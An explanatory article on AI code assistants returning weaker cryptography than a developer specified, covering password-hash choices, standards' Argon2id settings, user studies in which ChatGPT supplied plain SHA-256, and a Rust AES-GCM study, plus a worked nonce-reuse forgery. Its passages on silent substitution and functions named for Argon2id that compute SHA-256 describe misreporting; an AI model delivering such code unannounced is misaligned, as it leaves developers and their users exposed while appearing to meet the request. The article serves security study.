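# Weaker cryptography in AI-generated code when a secure design was specified

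## What it means to deliver weaker cryptography than was asked for

An AI code assistant uses a large language model to write software from instructions in ordinary language. Some of that software has to protect passwords or encrypt data, and a developer who knows cryptography will often specify which algorithm to use and sometimes which settings. The assistant may return code that runs but uses weaker cryptography than the developer specified.

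Suppose a developer asks for a function that stores passwords with Argon2id, an algorithm whose designers made it slow on purpose, and the assistant returns this:

```python
def hash_password(password: bytes, salt: bytes) -> str:
    return hashlib.sha256(salt + password).hexdigest()
```

SHA-256 is a fast, general-purpose algorithm. The developer's test creates a user, logs in with the right password, tries a wrong one, and passes, because a login only needs the function to give the same output for the same password and a different output for a different one. But the developer wanted Argon2id in case somebody steals the password table and has time to guess the passwords. A login test doesn't measure how much Argon2id would slow that guessing. David Ketler of Specops found Argon2id about 451 million times slower than SHA-256 on current cracking hardware, according to SC Media's *Argon2id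 password hashing neutralizes GPU advantage in cracking attempts* (2026).

### The building blocks

Cryptographers use the word primitive for a basic building block such as a hash function or a cipher. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, such as 256 bits for SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and it should be infeasible to work back from an output to an input, or to find two inputs that share an output. Researchers have found such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1.

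SHA-256 has a different problem. Whited (2026), in *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which writes the Internet's technical standards), classes SHA-256 as cryptographically secure but rules it out for storing passwords because it is too fast. So "weaker" in the example means weaker for that purpose. SHA-256 would still be a fine choice for checking that a download arrived intact. A plain hash is the result of running a fast function like SHA-256 once over a password.

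A password hash adds a salt and a work factor. The salt is a random value stored with the hash. It gives users with the same password different hashes, so an attacker has to work on each account separately and cannot prepare a table of hashes in advance. The work factor sets how much computation or memory is needed to compute each hash, which the server does once per login and an attacker has to do for every guess. The common password hashes are bcrypt, scrypt and Argon2id.

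Argon2id uses memory as well as time. *Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications* (Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, 2021), which developers usually cite as RFC 9106, specifies the algorithm. It first hashes the password, the salt and all the settings together into a 64-byte value. It then fills a large area of memory with 1,024-byte blocks, computing each block from the previous one and another elsewhere in the area. After making the configured number of passes over the memory, it combines the final blocks into the output. An attacker who wants to try a thousand guesses at once needs a thousand times as much memory. This removes most of the advantage of graphics cards, which are very good at running many small computations in parallel.

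A key derivation function (KDF) turns a secret into a cryptographic key, and the right KDF depends on the secret. An attacker's total work is the number of candidates multiplied by the work of trying each one. Eight letters in mixed case allow 52⁸ combinations, about 53 trillion, and people choose from far fewer than that, so whether an attack is practical depends on how much work each guess takes. Deriving a key from a password therefore calls for a slow function such as Argon2id, scrypt, or PBKDF2, an older design that repeats a keyed hash many thousands of times.

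A random 256-bit secret is one of 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly 10⁷⁷. An attacker can't try a useful share of them even if each guess takes almost no computation, so a fast KDF is enough. The usual one is HKDF, which condenses the secret into a fixed-length key with a keyed hash, then expands that key into as many separate keys as the program needs, each tied to a label. A developer is right to ask for HKDF to derive session keys from a random master key, but if an assistant runs a user's password through it, an attacker can test guesses about as fast as against a plain hash.

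The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar division in its rules for login systems. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* prescribe a salted password hashing scheme for passwords. Look-up secrets, such as recovery codes issued for later use, require only an approved hash function, with further requirements when the codes are short.

Authenticated encryption hides a message and detects any change to it. The common schemes are AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305. Each takes a key, a message and a nonce (a value that must never repeat under the same key), and produces the encrypted text and a short authentication tag. On decryption, the program recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result doesn't match the tag it received. Repeating a nonce even once can expose the contents of messages and let an attacker forge new ones. Older ways of using a cipher,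 such as AES in CBC mode, hide the message but have no tag, so the receiver may decrypt altered text without noticing.

Programs use random generators to produce keys, salts and many nonces. A cryptographic random generator produces values that nobody can predict, even after seeing earlier ones. Ordinary generators, which programmers use for simulations and games, don't guarantee this. For example, anyone who has seen 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs from Python's standard `random` module can calculate the rest. Its numbers still look random to a person reading them, and a program that uses them for session tokens will work.

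### Four ways to fall short

An assistant may deliver a weaker primitive than the developer specified, such as SHA-256 instead of Argon2id or AES-CBC instead of AES-GCM. Both replacements have legitimate uses, so a search for forbidden names may miss them, and a reviewer has to know what the code is for to recognize the substitution.

A deprecated primitive is one that standards bodies have withdrawn or advise against for the purpose, such as MD5, the old cipher DES, or AES in ECB mode, which turns equal blocks of a message into equal blocks of encrypted text and so leaves patterns visible. Deprecated primitives are normally weaker too, but they are a separate category here because the name alone is evidence of the problem, and a simple scanner can search for it.

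A home-made construction is a cipher, protocol or token format that the assistant writes for the occasion in place of a reviewed standard. It may be insecure even if all its components are sound. A loop that applies SHA-256 a hundred thousand times to a salted password resembles PBKDF2 and does slow an attacker down, but nobody has analysed that particular loop, and whoever takes over the code has to work out whether it loses any security. For login protocols, Whited advises against inventing mechanisms that no reputable body has standardized.

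The assistant may also use the primitive the developer named but break a condition on which its security depends. For example, it may repeat a nonce, put the key in the source code where anyone with a copy can read it, or set the work factor far too low. Biryukov and colleagues allow Argon2id to run with as little as 8 KiB of memory and a single pass, and they define its output even for an empty salt. They don't recommend these settings, but code that uses them still computes genuine Argon2id, and an attacker needs only a tiny fraction of the usual effort to guess passwords.

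Code that uses the requested algorithm but breaks a condition for its security falls short of the request, but it is not a substitution in the strict sense. Substitution means delivering a different primitive or construction from the one requested, and a developer who asked for Argon2id and received it with 8 KiB of memory did receive Argon2id. The distinction is separate from severity, since AES-GCM with a repeating nonce can be a disaster and swapping one sound scheme for another may do no harm. It does affect measured rates, because a study that looks for the wrong algorithm and a study that looks for any misuse will get different results from the same code. It also affects review, because a reviewer who checks the code for the name "Argon2id" will find it even though the memory setting is too low.

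### What the developer asked for and what the assistant disclosed

Whether a weak choice is a substitution depends on the request. A named request fixes the scheme, as in "hash the passwords with Argon2id" or "encrypt this file with AES-256-GCM". A security request states a goal, such as "store the passwords securely", or rules out known mistakes, such as "do not hard-code any keys", and leaves the assistant to pick at least part of the scheme. An open request, such as "write a login page", describes what the software should do and leaves the cryptography to the assistant.

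An assistant might use MD5 to hash passwords in response to three different requests. If the request was "hash the passwords with Argon2id", MD5 contradicts an instruction. If it was "store the passwords securely", MD5 fails to meet the stated goal, though the request didn't name an algorithm. If it was "write a login page", MD5 is a bad choice, but the request didn't rule it out. Users of all three programs are equally exposed if the password table leaks, but only the Argon2id case is evidence that assistants depart from a specified design.

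Most published figures on cryptography in AI-generated code come from security requests and open requests. These figures are good evidence of an assistant's habits but much weaker evidence of how often it overrides a named scheme, because naming the scheme may suppress the habit. An assistant could use MD5 often after open requests and almost never after requests that name a secure scheme. Only an experiment that names the scheme can show how often the assistant overrides it.

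A request that names an algorithm can still leave out the conditions that make it secure. "Use Argon2id" gives no memory setting, and "use AES-256-GCM" does not specify where the nonce should come from. Developers who write such requests probably assume that the name implies sensible defaults. The shortfall to expect from these requests is code that uses the named algorithm but breaks one of those conditions.

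A substitution is silent if the assistant does not mention it and declared if it does. An assistant that returns SHA-256 with the message "I could not find an Argon2 library here, so this version uses SHA-256; replace it before release" has not delivered the design, but the developer knows what is missing and can act. A code comment that reads "for demonstration only" is a partial declaration. It warns that something is unfit for real use but does not identify what the assistant replaced, and a developer who reads only the assistant's closing summary will not see it. A function named `hash_with_argon2` that computes SHA-256 is worse than a silent substitution, because the name will mislead even developers who read the code.

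### Which schemes the standards accept

For password storage, developers commonly turn to the Password Storage Cheat Sheet from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. OWASP ranks Argon2id first, then scrypt, then bcrypt with a work factor of at least 10. For systems that must comply with FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, it recommends PBKDF2 with 600,000 iterations of a keyed SHA-256.

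RFC 9106 has a more modest formal status than its number might suggest. It carries the consensus of a research group on cryptography attached to the IETF, which published it for information and not as an Internet standard. Whited's draft is aimed at becoming official best practice, and in August 2026 it was in the working group's last call for comments, so its figures could still change. All three sources favour Argon2id. They are a long way apart on how to set it:

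| Source of the setting | Memory | Passes | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, minimum | 19 MiB | 2 | 1 |
| Biryukov and colleagues, first recommendation | 2 GiB | 1 | 4 |
| Biryukov and colleagues, when memory is short | 64 MiB | 3 | 4 |
| Whited, minimum | 2 GiB | 2 | 1 |

(Lanes are the parts of the memory that the algorithm can fill in parallel.) The largest memory figure is more than a hundred times the smallest, so a claim that an Argon2id work factor is too low has to name the recommendation it relies on. Code with 19 MiB and two passes satisfies OWASP but falls far below the draft minimum. Plain SHA-256 fails under every one of these recommendations, so a study can count it with much less ambiguity.

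Whited and OWASP agree more closely on the older functions. Whited also sets a minimum of 600,000 iterations for PBKDF2, and asks for a cost parameter of at least 2¹⁷ for scrypt. For bcrypt, which Whited no longer recommends in new systems, Whited gives a work factor of 12 and OWASP gives 10. Each step doubles the work, so Whited's setting requires four times as much. As a rule of thumb, Whited suggests that a delay of about a quarter of a second may be acceptable at login.

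NIST's current password rules, final since July 2025, require a salt of at least 32 bits, a quarter of Whited's 16-byte minimum. They advise setting the cost factor as high as the server can handle and raising it as computers get faster, but they give no iteration count. For approved schemes, they refer readers to *Recommendation for Password-Based Key Derivation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2010), which specifies PBKDF2. In May 2023, NIST decided to revise that document and also approve a memory-hard function, though drafting had not begun at that point (NIST, 2023). The 2010 text was still the published version in July 2026.

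OWASP and the IETF's cryptographers back Argon2id, but it is not a NIST-approved scheme. A developer who works under federal rules may therefore have a good reason to ask for PBKDF2. If the assistant returns Argon2id because it is more modern, that is also a substitution, and it could put the developer out of compliance even though the passwords are, if anything, safer.

NIST has standardized AES-GCM for encryption, and ChaCha20-Poly1305 has an IETF specification. NIST lists the algorithms being phased out in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, whose second revision dates from March 2019. NIST's publication page lists the third revision (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) as an initial public draft with the comment period closed. In that draft, NIST proposes to retire ECB for confidentiality and to set a schedule for ending SHA-1 and the 224-bit hash functions. Cryptographers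 had warned against ECB long before, so "deprecated" can describe settled professional opinion well before there is a formal rule. NIST plans to withdraw SHA-1 by 31 December 2030, after which the federal government will not buy modules that still use it.

Some of the guidance is changing as of December 2026. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), issued on 4 November, announced a revision of its recommendation on deriving keys from existing secret keys, because research had found security problems in certain constructions, including problems with whether their output can be distinguished from random data. Comments are due by 18 December. The bulletin does not mention HKDF, which has a separate specification. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to replace signature and key-establishment algorithms that a quantum computer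 could break, which is a separate issue from password hashing. On 3 December, NIST (2026) also published a statement on the implications of recent research for cryptographic security, which a developer choosing a scheme now should read alongside the older documents.

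## SHA-256 in place of bcrypt: the password storage experiments

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, asked developers to write the code that saves a new user's password, and recorded some participants' screens. They ran a laboratory study with 21 computer science students between August and November 2023 and an online study with 80 freelance developers between February and June 2024. Most participants who used an AI assistant used ChatGPT. Newer models have since replaced the versions they used, so the rates describe outdated assistants. The researchers argue that developers' habits change more slowly than the tools. That's plausible for what people type into an assistant, but we can infer little from it about how a current model would answer.

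Participants had to finish the registration feature of a university social network in Java. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. The first got only the task. The second was also told to use an AI tool of their choice, the third was given the sentence "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", and the fourth got both instructions. The first and third groups could use AI if they wanted to.

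These instructions gave the first two groups an open request and the other two a security request. None named a hash function, so the experiment can't show how often an assistant overrides a named scheme. But the recordings show how a developer can start with a recommendation of bcrypt and finish with SHA-256.

### Two students and a missing library

Two students in the fourth group, whom Yardim and colleagues call SA3 and SA4, took this route.

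After ChatGPT explained password hashing and salting, SA3 asked how to hash a password in Java with a random salt. ChatGPT suggested bcrypt. Java's standard library doesn't include bcrypt, and SA3 preferred not to add an outside library, so the student asked, "Can I do this in pure Java(20), without relying on external libraries?" ChatGPT replied with code that generated a salt and hashed the password with SHA-256. SA3 pasted in the code, and the finished program used it.

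SA4 also got a recommendation to use bcrypt after asking ChatGPT about password hashing. The answer included a salt, multiple iterations and secure sample code, but SA4 had trouble importing the library. The student's next prompt was "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password", and ChatGPT answered with an unsalted SHA-256 example, which SA4 used. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT left out the salt because the prompt asked only about hashing.

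The string that bcrypt produces for storage in the database includes a salt and a work factor. SHA-256 has neither, so a developer who replaces bcrypt with SHA-256 loses both protections unless someone adds them separately. SA3 had asked for a random salt at the start and kept it, but neither student got a work factor.

Java's standard library does include PBKDF2, however. A third student in the same group, SA1, asked ChatGPT about secure password storage and received PBKDF2 code that needed no outside library. It takes about as much typing as salted SHA-256:

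```java
// Salted SHA-256, one pass
MessageDigest md = MessageDigest.getInstance("SHA-256");
md.update(salt);
byte[] fastHash = md.digest(password.getBytes(StandardCharsets.UTF_8));

// PBKDF2, 600,000 iterations
var spec = new PBEKeySpec(password.toCharArray(), salt, 600_000, 256);
byte[] slowHash = SecretKeyFactory.getInstance("PBKDF2WithHmacSHA256")
        .generateSecret(spec).getEncoded();
```

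OWASP recommends 600,000 iterations. SA1's submission used only 1,000 and lost half a point for it. The researchers attribute the low count to a change the student made.

### Who made the substitution?

SA3 gave up bcrypt because they didn't want a library, and SA4 because they couldn't get one to work. ChatGPT had recommended bcrypt, and neither student had asked for it by name. These cases therefore don't meet the strict definition of substitution, which requires ChatGPT to replace a primitive that the developer requested.

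But slow hashing is still possible without external libraries. ChatGPT chose SHA-256 when it could have chosen PBKDF2, a suitable slow hash that met the new constraint. Students who needed the advice were unlikely to know to ask for PBKDF2. The students decided to drop bcrypt, but the choice of a plain hash to replace it was mostly ChatGPT's mistake.

SA4's "cannot" was also a little misleading. The recordings show students trying to import secure libraries, running into errors and giving up, and Yardim and colleagues conclude that these difficulties led to the switch more than any belief that libraries were forbidden. SA4 told ChatGPT only that using libraries was impossible. ChatGPT might have done better to ask what had gone wrong with the import.

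It is less certain whether ChatGPT warned about the downgrade. The researchers mention no warning in either exchange, and they recommend that assistants warn developers who ask for an insecure fallback, but they don't print its full answers.

Something similar could happen when a developer asks for bcrypt by name. The import fails, and the developer then asks for code that runs without bcrypt, or the agent tries to write it. A current coding agent can often install the package itself, which would have solved SA4's problem, but a sandbox with no network access or a company rule against new dependencies would prevent that.

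In another recording, A4, a student in the second group, read OWASP's Password Storage Cheat Sheet, which recommended Argon2id but gave no sample code, and then typed "java argon2id" into Microsoft Copilot. Copilot supplied the code, and A4 followed links from the same answer to work out how to add the library. A4's submission was the only one in either study to earn full marks. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often naming a scheme in the prompt produces it.

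Only eight of the 21 students managed to store a password, mainly because of trouble with the database. Seven of those eight hashed it. The eighth, A1, had asked ChatGPT about password validation. The answer mentioned bcrypt among several functional suggestions, and A1 used all of them except bcrypt.

In interviews, fourteen students said they didn't trust AI assistants' security suggestions and eleven stressed that answers need checking, but only two checked every piece of code before using it. One of those two, SA3, still accepted the SHA-256 code. Checking doesn't help much if the developer doesn't know that a password hash should be slow. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, studied this problem with 76 freelancers, some of whom used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to give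 insecure advice. Yardim and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that misplaced trust in an assistant can make code less secure.

### What the freelancers submitted

The 80 freelancers averaged nearly seven years of Java experience, and each group had 20 of them. The researchers asked anyone whose code left passwords readable to submit a secure revision. They asked 32 of the 40 freelancers who had received no security instruction, and 9 of the 40 who had received one.

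The security instruction also raised scores on a scale from 0 to 7. First submissions averaged 1.3 points with no extra instruction and 0.3 with the AI instruction alone, compared with 4.0 with the security instruction alone and 3.3 with both. Each group with the security instruction scored significantly higher than each group without it. Adding the AI instruction to the security instruction made no significant difference.

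After the revisions, 43 of the 80 freelancers had bcrypt. Another 19 had a plain hash, and eight had only Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. Nobody used Argon2. The individual results allow a closer look at the 40 freelancers who had the security instruction from the start, split by whether they reported using AI:

| Final password storage | Used AI (24) | Did not use AI (16) |
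|---|---|---|
| bcrypt | 17 | 5 |
| PBKDF2, or SHA-256 repeated 100,000 times | 0 | 4 |
| Plain SHA-256, SHA-512 or MD5 | 6 | 3 |
| Base64 or no protection | 1 | 4 |

The six AI users who submitted plain hashes had all used ChatGPT. Five submitted single-pass SHA-256 and one submitted MD5, all without a salt. These six were a quarter of the AI users. Three of the 16 non-users also submitted plain hashes, a similar share given the small numbers. The AI users were much more likely than non-users to end up with bcrypt and less likely to leave passwords unprotected.

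The researchers didn't record the freelancers' screens, so it isn't clear how the six programs came to use plain hashes. ChatGPT may have proposed SHA-256, or the freelancers may have asked for it or written that part themselves. All six programs call `MessageDigest`, a class in Java's standard library, which is consistent with the route SA3 and SA4 took but doesn't prove that the freelancers followed it. Some freelancers may not have known better, since about half of the 80 had misconceptions about password storage, such as treating hashing and encryption as the same thing.

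One of the 17 bcrypt programs used bcrypt through a PostgreSQL extension with a cost factor of only 6, so an attacker could guess passwords 16 times faster than at a cost factor of 10.

### How far AI helped

The strongest result in favour of AI comes from the fourth group, which received both instructions. The 13 freelancers who used AI scored significantly higher on their first submissions than the seven who did not (p = 0.0142). Calculated from the individual scores, the averages were 4.6 for AI users and 0.9 for non-users. Nine of the 13 AI users submitted bcrypt at the first attempt, compared with one of the seven non-users. The other six non-users left the passwords readable.

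This is a large difference, and it contrasts with an earlier Stanford user study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code. For most of these freelancers, asking ChatGPT was a good way to get a proper password hash. The second group provides some support too, since AI users produced more secure revisions than non-users after the researchers asked for security.

Still, the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but not whether participants used AI. Everyone in the fourth group was told to use it, so the seven who didn't had already disregarded one of their two instructions, and people who skip one may be more likely to skip the other. Yardim and colleagues raise this possibility and answer that half of the six who left passwords readable believed their code was secure. Those three hadn't ignored the security instruction, then, but they may have known less about passwords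 than the AI users did, which would widen the gap whether or not ChatGPT helped.

The researchers also compare their freelancers with an earlier group from before ChatGPT. Average first scores rose from 0.4 to 1.3 without a security instruction and from 1.8 to 4.0 with one, which the researchers credit to AI assistance. This comparison is weaker evidence because the earlier freelancers came from a different hiring platform and several years of other changes separate the two studies. In the group with no extra instruction, eight of the 13 freelancers who ended up with bcrypt also reported using no AI.

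### What the security score measures

The scale awards one point for each of seven properties: hashing the password, salting it, generating the salt at random, making the salt at least 32 bits long, producing a hash of at least 160 bits, repeating the computation enough times, and using a memory-hard function. For PBKDF2, 10,000 iterations earn the full point for repetition and 1,000 earn half. For bcrypt, the threshold is a work factor of 10. A score of six counts as industry standard.

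SA3's salted SHA-256 earned five points because it lacked only repetition and a memory-hard function. A student who used PBKDF2 with 65,536 iterations also earned five. That code got the point for repetition but lost one because its hash was only 128 bits long. Three freelancers submitted the same PBKDF2 configuration and received the same score.

These two programs are not equally secure. A 128-bit hash is long enough to stop wrong guesses from matching by accident, so the shorter length barely helps an attacker. Leaving out the repetition lets an attacker test each guess with tens of thousands of times less computation. But both faults count equally on the scale. Three of its points are also for properties of the salt, so adding a salt to SHA-256 can raise its score from two to five without making it slower to compute.

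Counting which functions people used is a better way to measure the use of weaker primitives than comparing average scores. The result still favours AI by this measure, since nine of 13 submissions in the AI group used bcrypt, against one of seven in the comparison group.

### The time and cost of ten billion guesses

Suppose an attacker steals a password table and has a list of ten billion candidate passwords. A list of variations on leaked passwords can easily grow that long.

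The security company Specops has published speeds for a machine with eight Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards, which costs about $5 an hour to rent. The rates for SHA-256 and Argon2id come from Specops' *Does Argon2 Mean Your Password is Uncrackable?*, updated in July 2026. The time for bcrypt comes from Specops' *Cracking bcrypt*, from November 2025. Dividing ten billion by the number of guesses per second gives the time, and multiplying by the hourly rent gives the cost:

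| Function | Guesses per second | Time for ten billion | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 221 billion | 0.045 seconds | well under a cent |
| bcrypt, cost 10 | about 77,000 | 36 hours | $180 |
| Argon2id | 490 | 236 days | about $28,000 |

The bcrypt table doesn't state its cost factor, but the rate fits a cost of 10, the lowest of the three settings that Specops tested. Specops, which sells password-security products, gives no memory setting for Argon2id, so the time could be much longer or shorter than 236 days for a particular program. In its tests, one server processor made 730 Argon2id guesses a second, more than the eight graphics cards combined. At that rate, the time would fall to 159 days.

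Specops gives no rate for PBKDF2 on this machine. Each iteration takes about two SHA-256 computations, so a rough estimate of the cracking time is 15 hours with the 600,000 iterations OWASP recommends, and about a minute and a half with the 1,000 in SA1's program. SA3 could have used PBKDF2 with 600,000 iterations without adding a library.

With SA4's unsalted SHA-256, the attacker does the 0.045 seconds of hashing once for the whole table. With SA3's salted version, the attacker has to repeat the hashing for each account. For a million accounts, that takes about 12.6 hours and costs $63, which is a million times more than without the salt but still cheap. The same attack on a million bcrypt hashes would cost $180 million.

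The choice of function matters most for passwords that are neither very common nor long and random. A password like "123456" gets little protection from any of the three functions because it will be among the first few guesses. The choice also matters little for a long random password, since the same machine would need more than 460 years to try every 12-character combination of letters and digits, even against SHA-256.

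### How much Argon2 helps, and for which passwords

Tippe and Berner (2025), in *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software*, estimated how many accounts fall into that middle range. They gave a simulated attacker a fixed budget per account and calculated how many guesses that budget would buy. They based the price of a SHA-256 guess on Bitcoin mining, which uses that function. For Argon2id, they used Monero, a cryptocurrency whose mining algorithm is partly built on a variant of Argon2, and assumed that the price of a guess is proportional to the memory setting.

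They ran the attack on two sets of passwords. The first was 16.4 million real passwords of at least eight characters from the 2009 leak of the website RockYou. For the second, they doubled the estimated strength of each password in bits, to imitate users under a stricter password policy. With a budget of $1 per account, the attacker recovered these shares:

| Passwords | SHA-256 | Argon2id, 46 MiB | Argon2id, 2 GiB |
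|---|---|---|---|
| RockYou | 99.8% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Doubled strength | 88.3% | 50.7% | 38.9% |

For the stronger passwords, moving from SHA-256 to Argon2id with 46 MiB of memory and a single pass, one of OWASP's settings, protects almost 38 more accounts in every hundred. Going on to 2 GiB takes about 44 times as much memory and protects another 12. Replacing SHA-256 therefore protects far more accounts than choosing the best Argon2id setting, and an assistant that returns SHA-256 gives up that protection.

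For the RockYou passwords, Argon2id hardly seems to help. But this depends heavily on the mining prices, which Tippe and Berner acknowledge may understate Argon2's protection, since few attackers can match the efficiency of a large mining pool. When they estimated the price from the electricity use of ordinary processors, an Argon2 guess was more than 100,000 times as expensive.

Specops's rental prices support the same conclusion. At 490 guesses a second and $5 an hour, a dollar buys about 350,000 Argon2id guesses. The median RockYou password in the simulation has a strength of 21.7 bits, or about 3.4 million guesses, so a dollar wouldn't be enough to crack it. The same dollar buys about 159 trillion SHA-256 guesses, far more than enough. An attacker who rents graphics cards and spends a dollar per password would therefore leave more than half of even these weak passwords uncracked under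 Argon2id, at least at the settings Specops used, which it didn't state. The doubled passwords are also only a model, and nobody knows how closely they match what people choose today.

Tippe and Berner also examined how GitHub projects configure Argon2id. Of 161 projects, 75 (46.6%) used settings weaker than a threshold based on OWASP's recommendations. The share was 60.3% among projects created up to 2018 and 33.3% among those created from 2022 to 2024. Password managers and file encryption tools were no better than other applications. The most common configuration, found in 33 projects, made three passes over only 4 MiB of memory. The researchers attribute such shared configurations mainly to library defaults. A developer who asks for Argon2id without specifying settings could end up with those defaults, whether a person or an assistant writes the code.

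## AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305 requested by name in Rust

The instructions in the password experiments never named a scheme, but Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) named one in every prompt in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder to write programs that encrypt and decrypt with AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305 in Rust, a programming language with a strict compiler. Newer models have since replaced all three.

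Of the 240 programs, 56 compiled. The researchers report no case among those 56 of a model swapping the named scheme for a weaker one. One program reused a nonce, and another had a fixed key in its source code.

### How the two schemes encrypt and authenticate

Both schemes turn the key and the nonce into a long sequence of random-looking bytes, called the keystream, and XOR it with the message. XOR (written ⊕) gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Decryption XORs the result with the same keystream, which restores the message.

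Nir and Langley (2018), in *ChaCha20 & Poly1305*, specify ChaCha20-Poly1305, which takes a 256-bit key and a 96-bit nonce:

1. The ChaCha20 function mixes the key, the nonce and a counter into a block of 64 bytes. With the counter at 0, the first half of the block becomes a one-time authentication key, which consists of two numbers, r and s.
2. With the counter at 1, 2, 3 and so on, the blocks form the keystream. The program XORs it with the message to get the ciphertext.
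3. The Poly1305 function computes the authentication tag from the ciphertext and any associated data, which is data that the sender leaves readable but wants to protect from changes, such as an address. It splits this input into 16-byte blocks, adds a final block with the two lengths, and treats each block as a number. Starting from zero, it adds a block to the running total, multiplies by r, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2¹³⁰ − 5. After the last block it adds s and keeps the lowest 128 bits.

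AES-GCM has the same overall shape but uses the block cipher AES, which scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a key. The steps in NIST's specification, for the usual 96-bit nonce, are:

1. AES encrypts a block of zeros. The result, H, is the authentication key.
2. The program attaches a 32-bit counter to the nonce and encrypts the combination. The result for counter 1 is a mask, which it saves for the tag. The results for 2, 3 and so on form the keystream.
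3. The program XORs the keystream with the message.
4. A function called GHASH processes the associated data, the ciphertext and their lengths in 16-byte blocks. It XORs each block into a running value and multiplies by H, using a special multiplication defined on 128-bit blocks. The program XORs the final value with the mask to get the tag.

A repeated nonce does more damage in AES-GCM than in ChaCha20-Poly1305, because H in AES-GCM stays the same for as long as the key does, while r and s in ChaCha20-Poly1305 change with every nonce.

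### What one repeated nonce gives away

If a program encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, it uses the same keystream for both. The XOR of the two ciphertexts then equals the XOR of the two messages, because the keystream K cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The four keystream bytes below come from a worked example by Nir and Langley, and here they encrypt two payment amounts. The bytes are in hexadecimal, and the character "1" is the byte 31.

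| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystream | 9f | 7b | e9 | 5d |
| First message, "1000" | 31 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| First ciphertext | ae | 4b | d9 | 6d |
| Second message, "2750" | 32 | 37 | 35 | 30 |
| Second ciphertext | ad | 4c | dc | 6d |
| XOR of the ciphertexts | 03 | 07 | 05 | 00 |
| XOR of the messages | 03 | 07 | 05 | 00 |

An eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts without the key and get 03 07 05 00. The final 00 means that both amounts end in the same digit. If the eavesdropper also knows that the first amount was 1000, XORing it with 03 07 05 00 gives the second amount, 2750.

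A repeated nonce also makes forgery possible. The algebra is simplest for AES-GCM with two messages of one block each, equal in length and without associated data. Call the length block L and the mask M. The tag for a ciphertext block C is

T = C·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ M

With the same nonce and the same length, M and L·H are identical in both tags, so they cancel out:

T₁ ⊕ T₂ = (C₁ ⊕ C₂)·H²

The attacker has intercepted everything in this equation except H. Dividing gives H², and every value in this number system has exactly one square root, so the attacker can compute H. Longer messages give an equation with several possible solutions, which the attacker can narrow down using further messages.

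With H, the attacker can take any other message sent under the same key, work out its mask from its tag, and produce valid tags for altered versions of it. One repeated nonce therefore weakens the authentication of every message under that key. The attack is well enough known to be a Cryptopals exercise, *Key-Recovery Attacks on GCM with Repeated Nonces*. *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries*, by Böck, Zauner and colleagues, reports an internet-wide scan that found 184 web servers, some at financial institutions, that repeated AES-GCM nonces, and demonstrates a working forgery.

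The same approach works against ChaCha20-Poly1305. Subtracting one tag from the other cancels s and leaves an equation in r. But the attacker learns r and s only for the repeated nonce, so messages with other nonces stay safe.

Programs commonly avoid repeating a nonce by using a counter or by choosing nonces at random. Nir and Langley recommend a counter and rule out random nonces, because a random choice can't guarantee uniqueness. NIST accepts random nonces for AES-GCM but limits them to 2³² encryptions per key. The chance of any repeat among n random 96-bit nonces is about n²/2⁹⁷, so at that limit it is about 2⁻³³, or one in 8.6 billion. Random nonces are fine in practice for a program that encrypts a few thousand files. NIST is still revising its GCM standard and asked for more comments in its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) before writing a draft.

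### The prompts and the results

Elsayed and colleagues wrote four versions of the request. The shortest began "Write a complete Rust program that implements AES-256-GCM encryption and decryption" and specified the library, `aes-gcm`. The second added general requirements, including that the program be cryptographically secure and compile without errors. The third required the model to answer some questions before writing the code, including one about the scheme's most critical security requirement. The fourth prohibited hard-coded keys, reused nonces and the Rust function `unwrap()`, and specified which functions to use for keys and nonces.

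The prompts for ChaCha20-Poly1305 had the same structure. With three models, two schemes and four prompts there were 24 combinations, and the researchers generated ten programs for each. They then checked the programs that compiled with CodeQL, GitHub's general-purpose code scanner, and with an analyzer of their own that looks for nine kinds of cryptographic mistake. Their analyzer's main results were:

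| Finding | Severity | Programs (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| `unwrap()` or `expect()` on a cryptographic call | Medium | 32 |
| Same nonce in more than one encryption call | Critical | 1 |
| Key written into the source code | Critical | 1 |
| Non-cryptographic random generator | High | 0 |
| Removed interface, or AES without authentication | Medium | 0 |

The paper's headline figure is that 57% of the compiled programs (32 of 56) had vulnerabilities. These are the 32 programs in the first row, and they include the two with critical faults. If the first row were not counted, only those two would still count as vulnerable, and the figure would be 2 of 56, or 3.6%.

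Calling `unwrap()` is a much smaller problem than reusing a nonce. A Rust function that can fail returns either a result or an error. `unwrap()` extracts the result, but if there is an error, the program panics, which normally stops it. `expect()` does the same but prints a message chosen by the programmer. If somebody tampers with a ciphertext, decryption returns an error and the program panics. The tampered message is still rejected, but an attacker may be able to crash a service by sending it invalid ciphertexts. That is worth fixing in a server, but calling `unwrap()` is normal in a short sample program. The example in an older edition of the AES library's documentation, Docs.rs' *Crate aes_gcm*, calls `expect()`, with a comment that the error should be handled.

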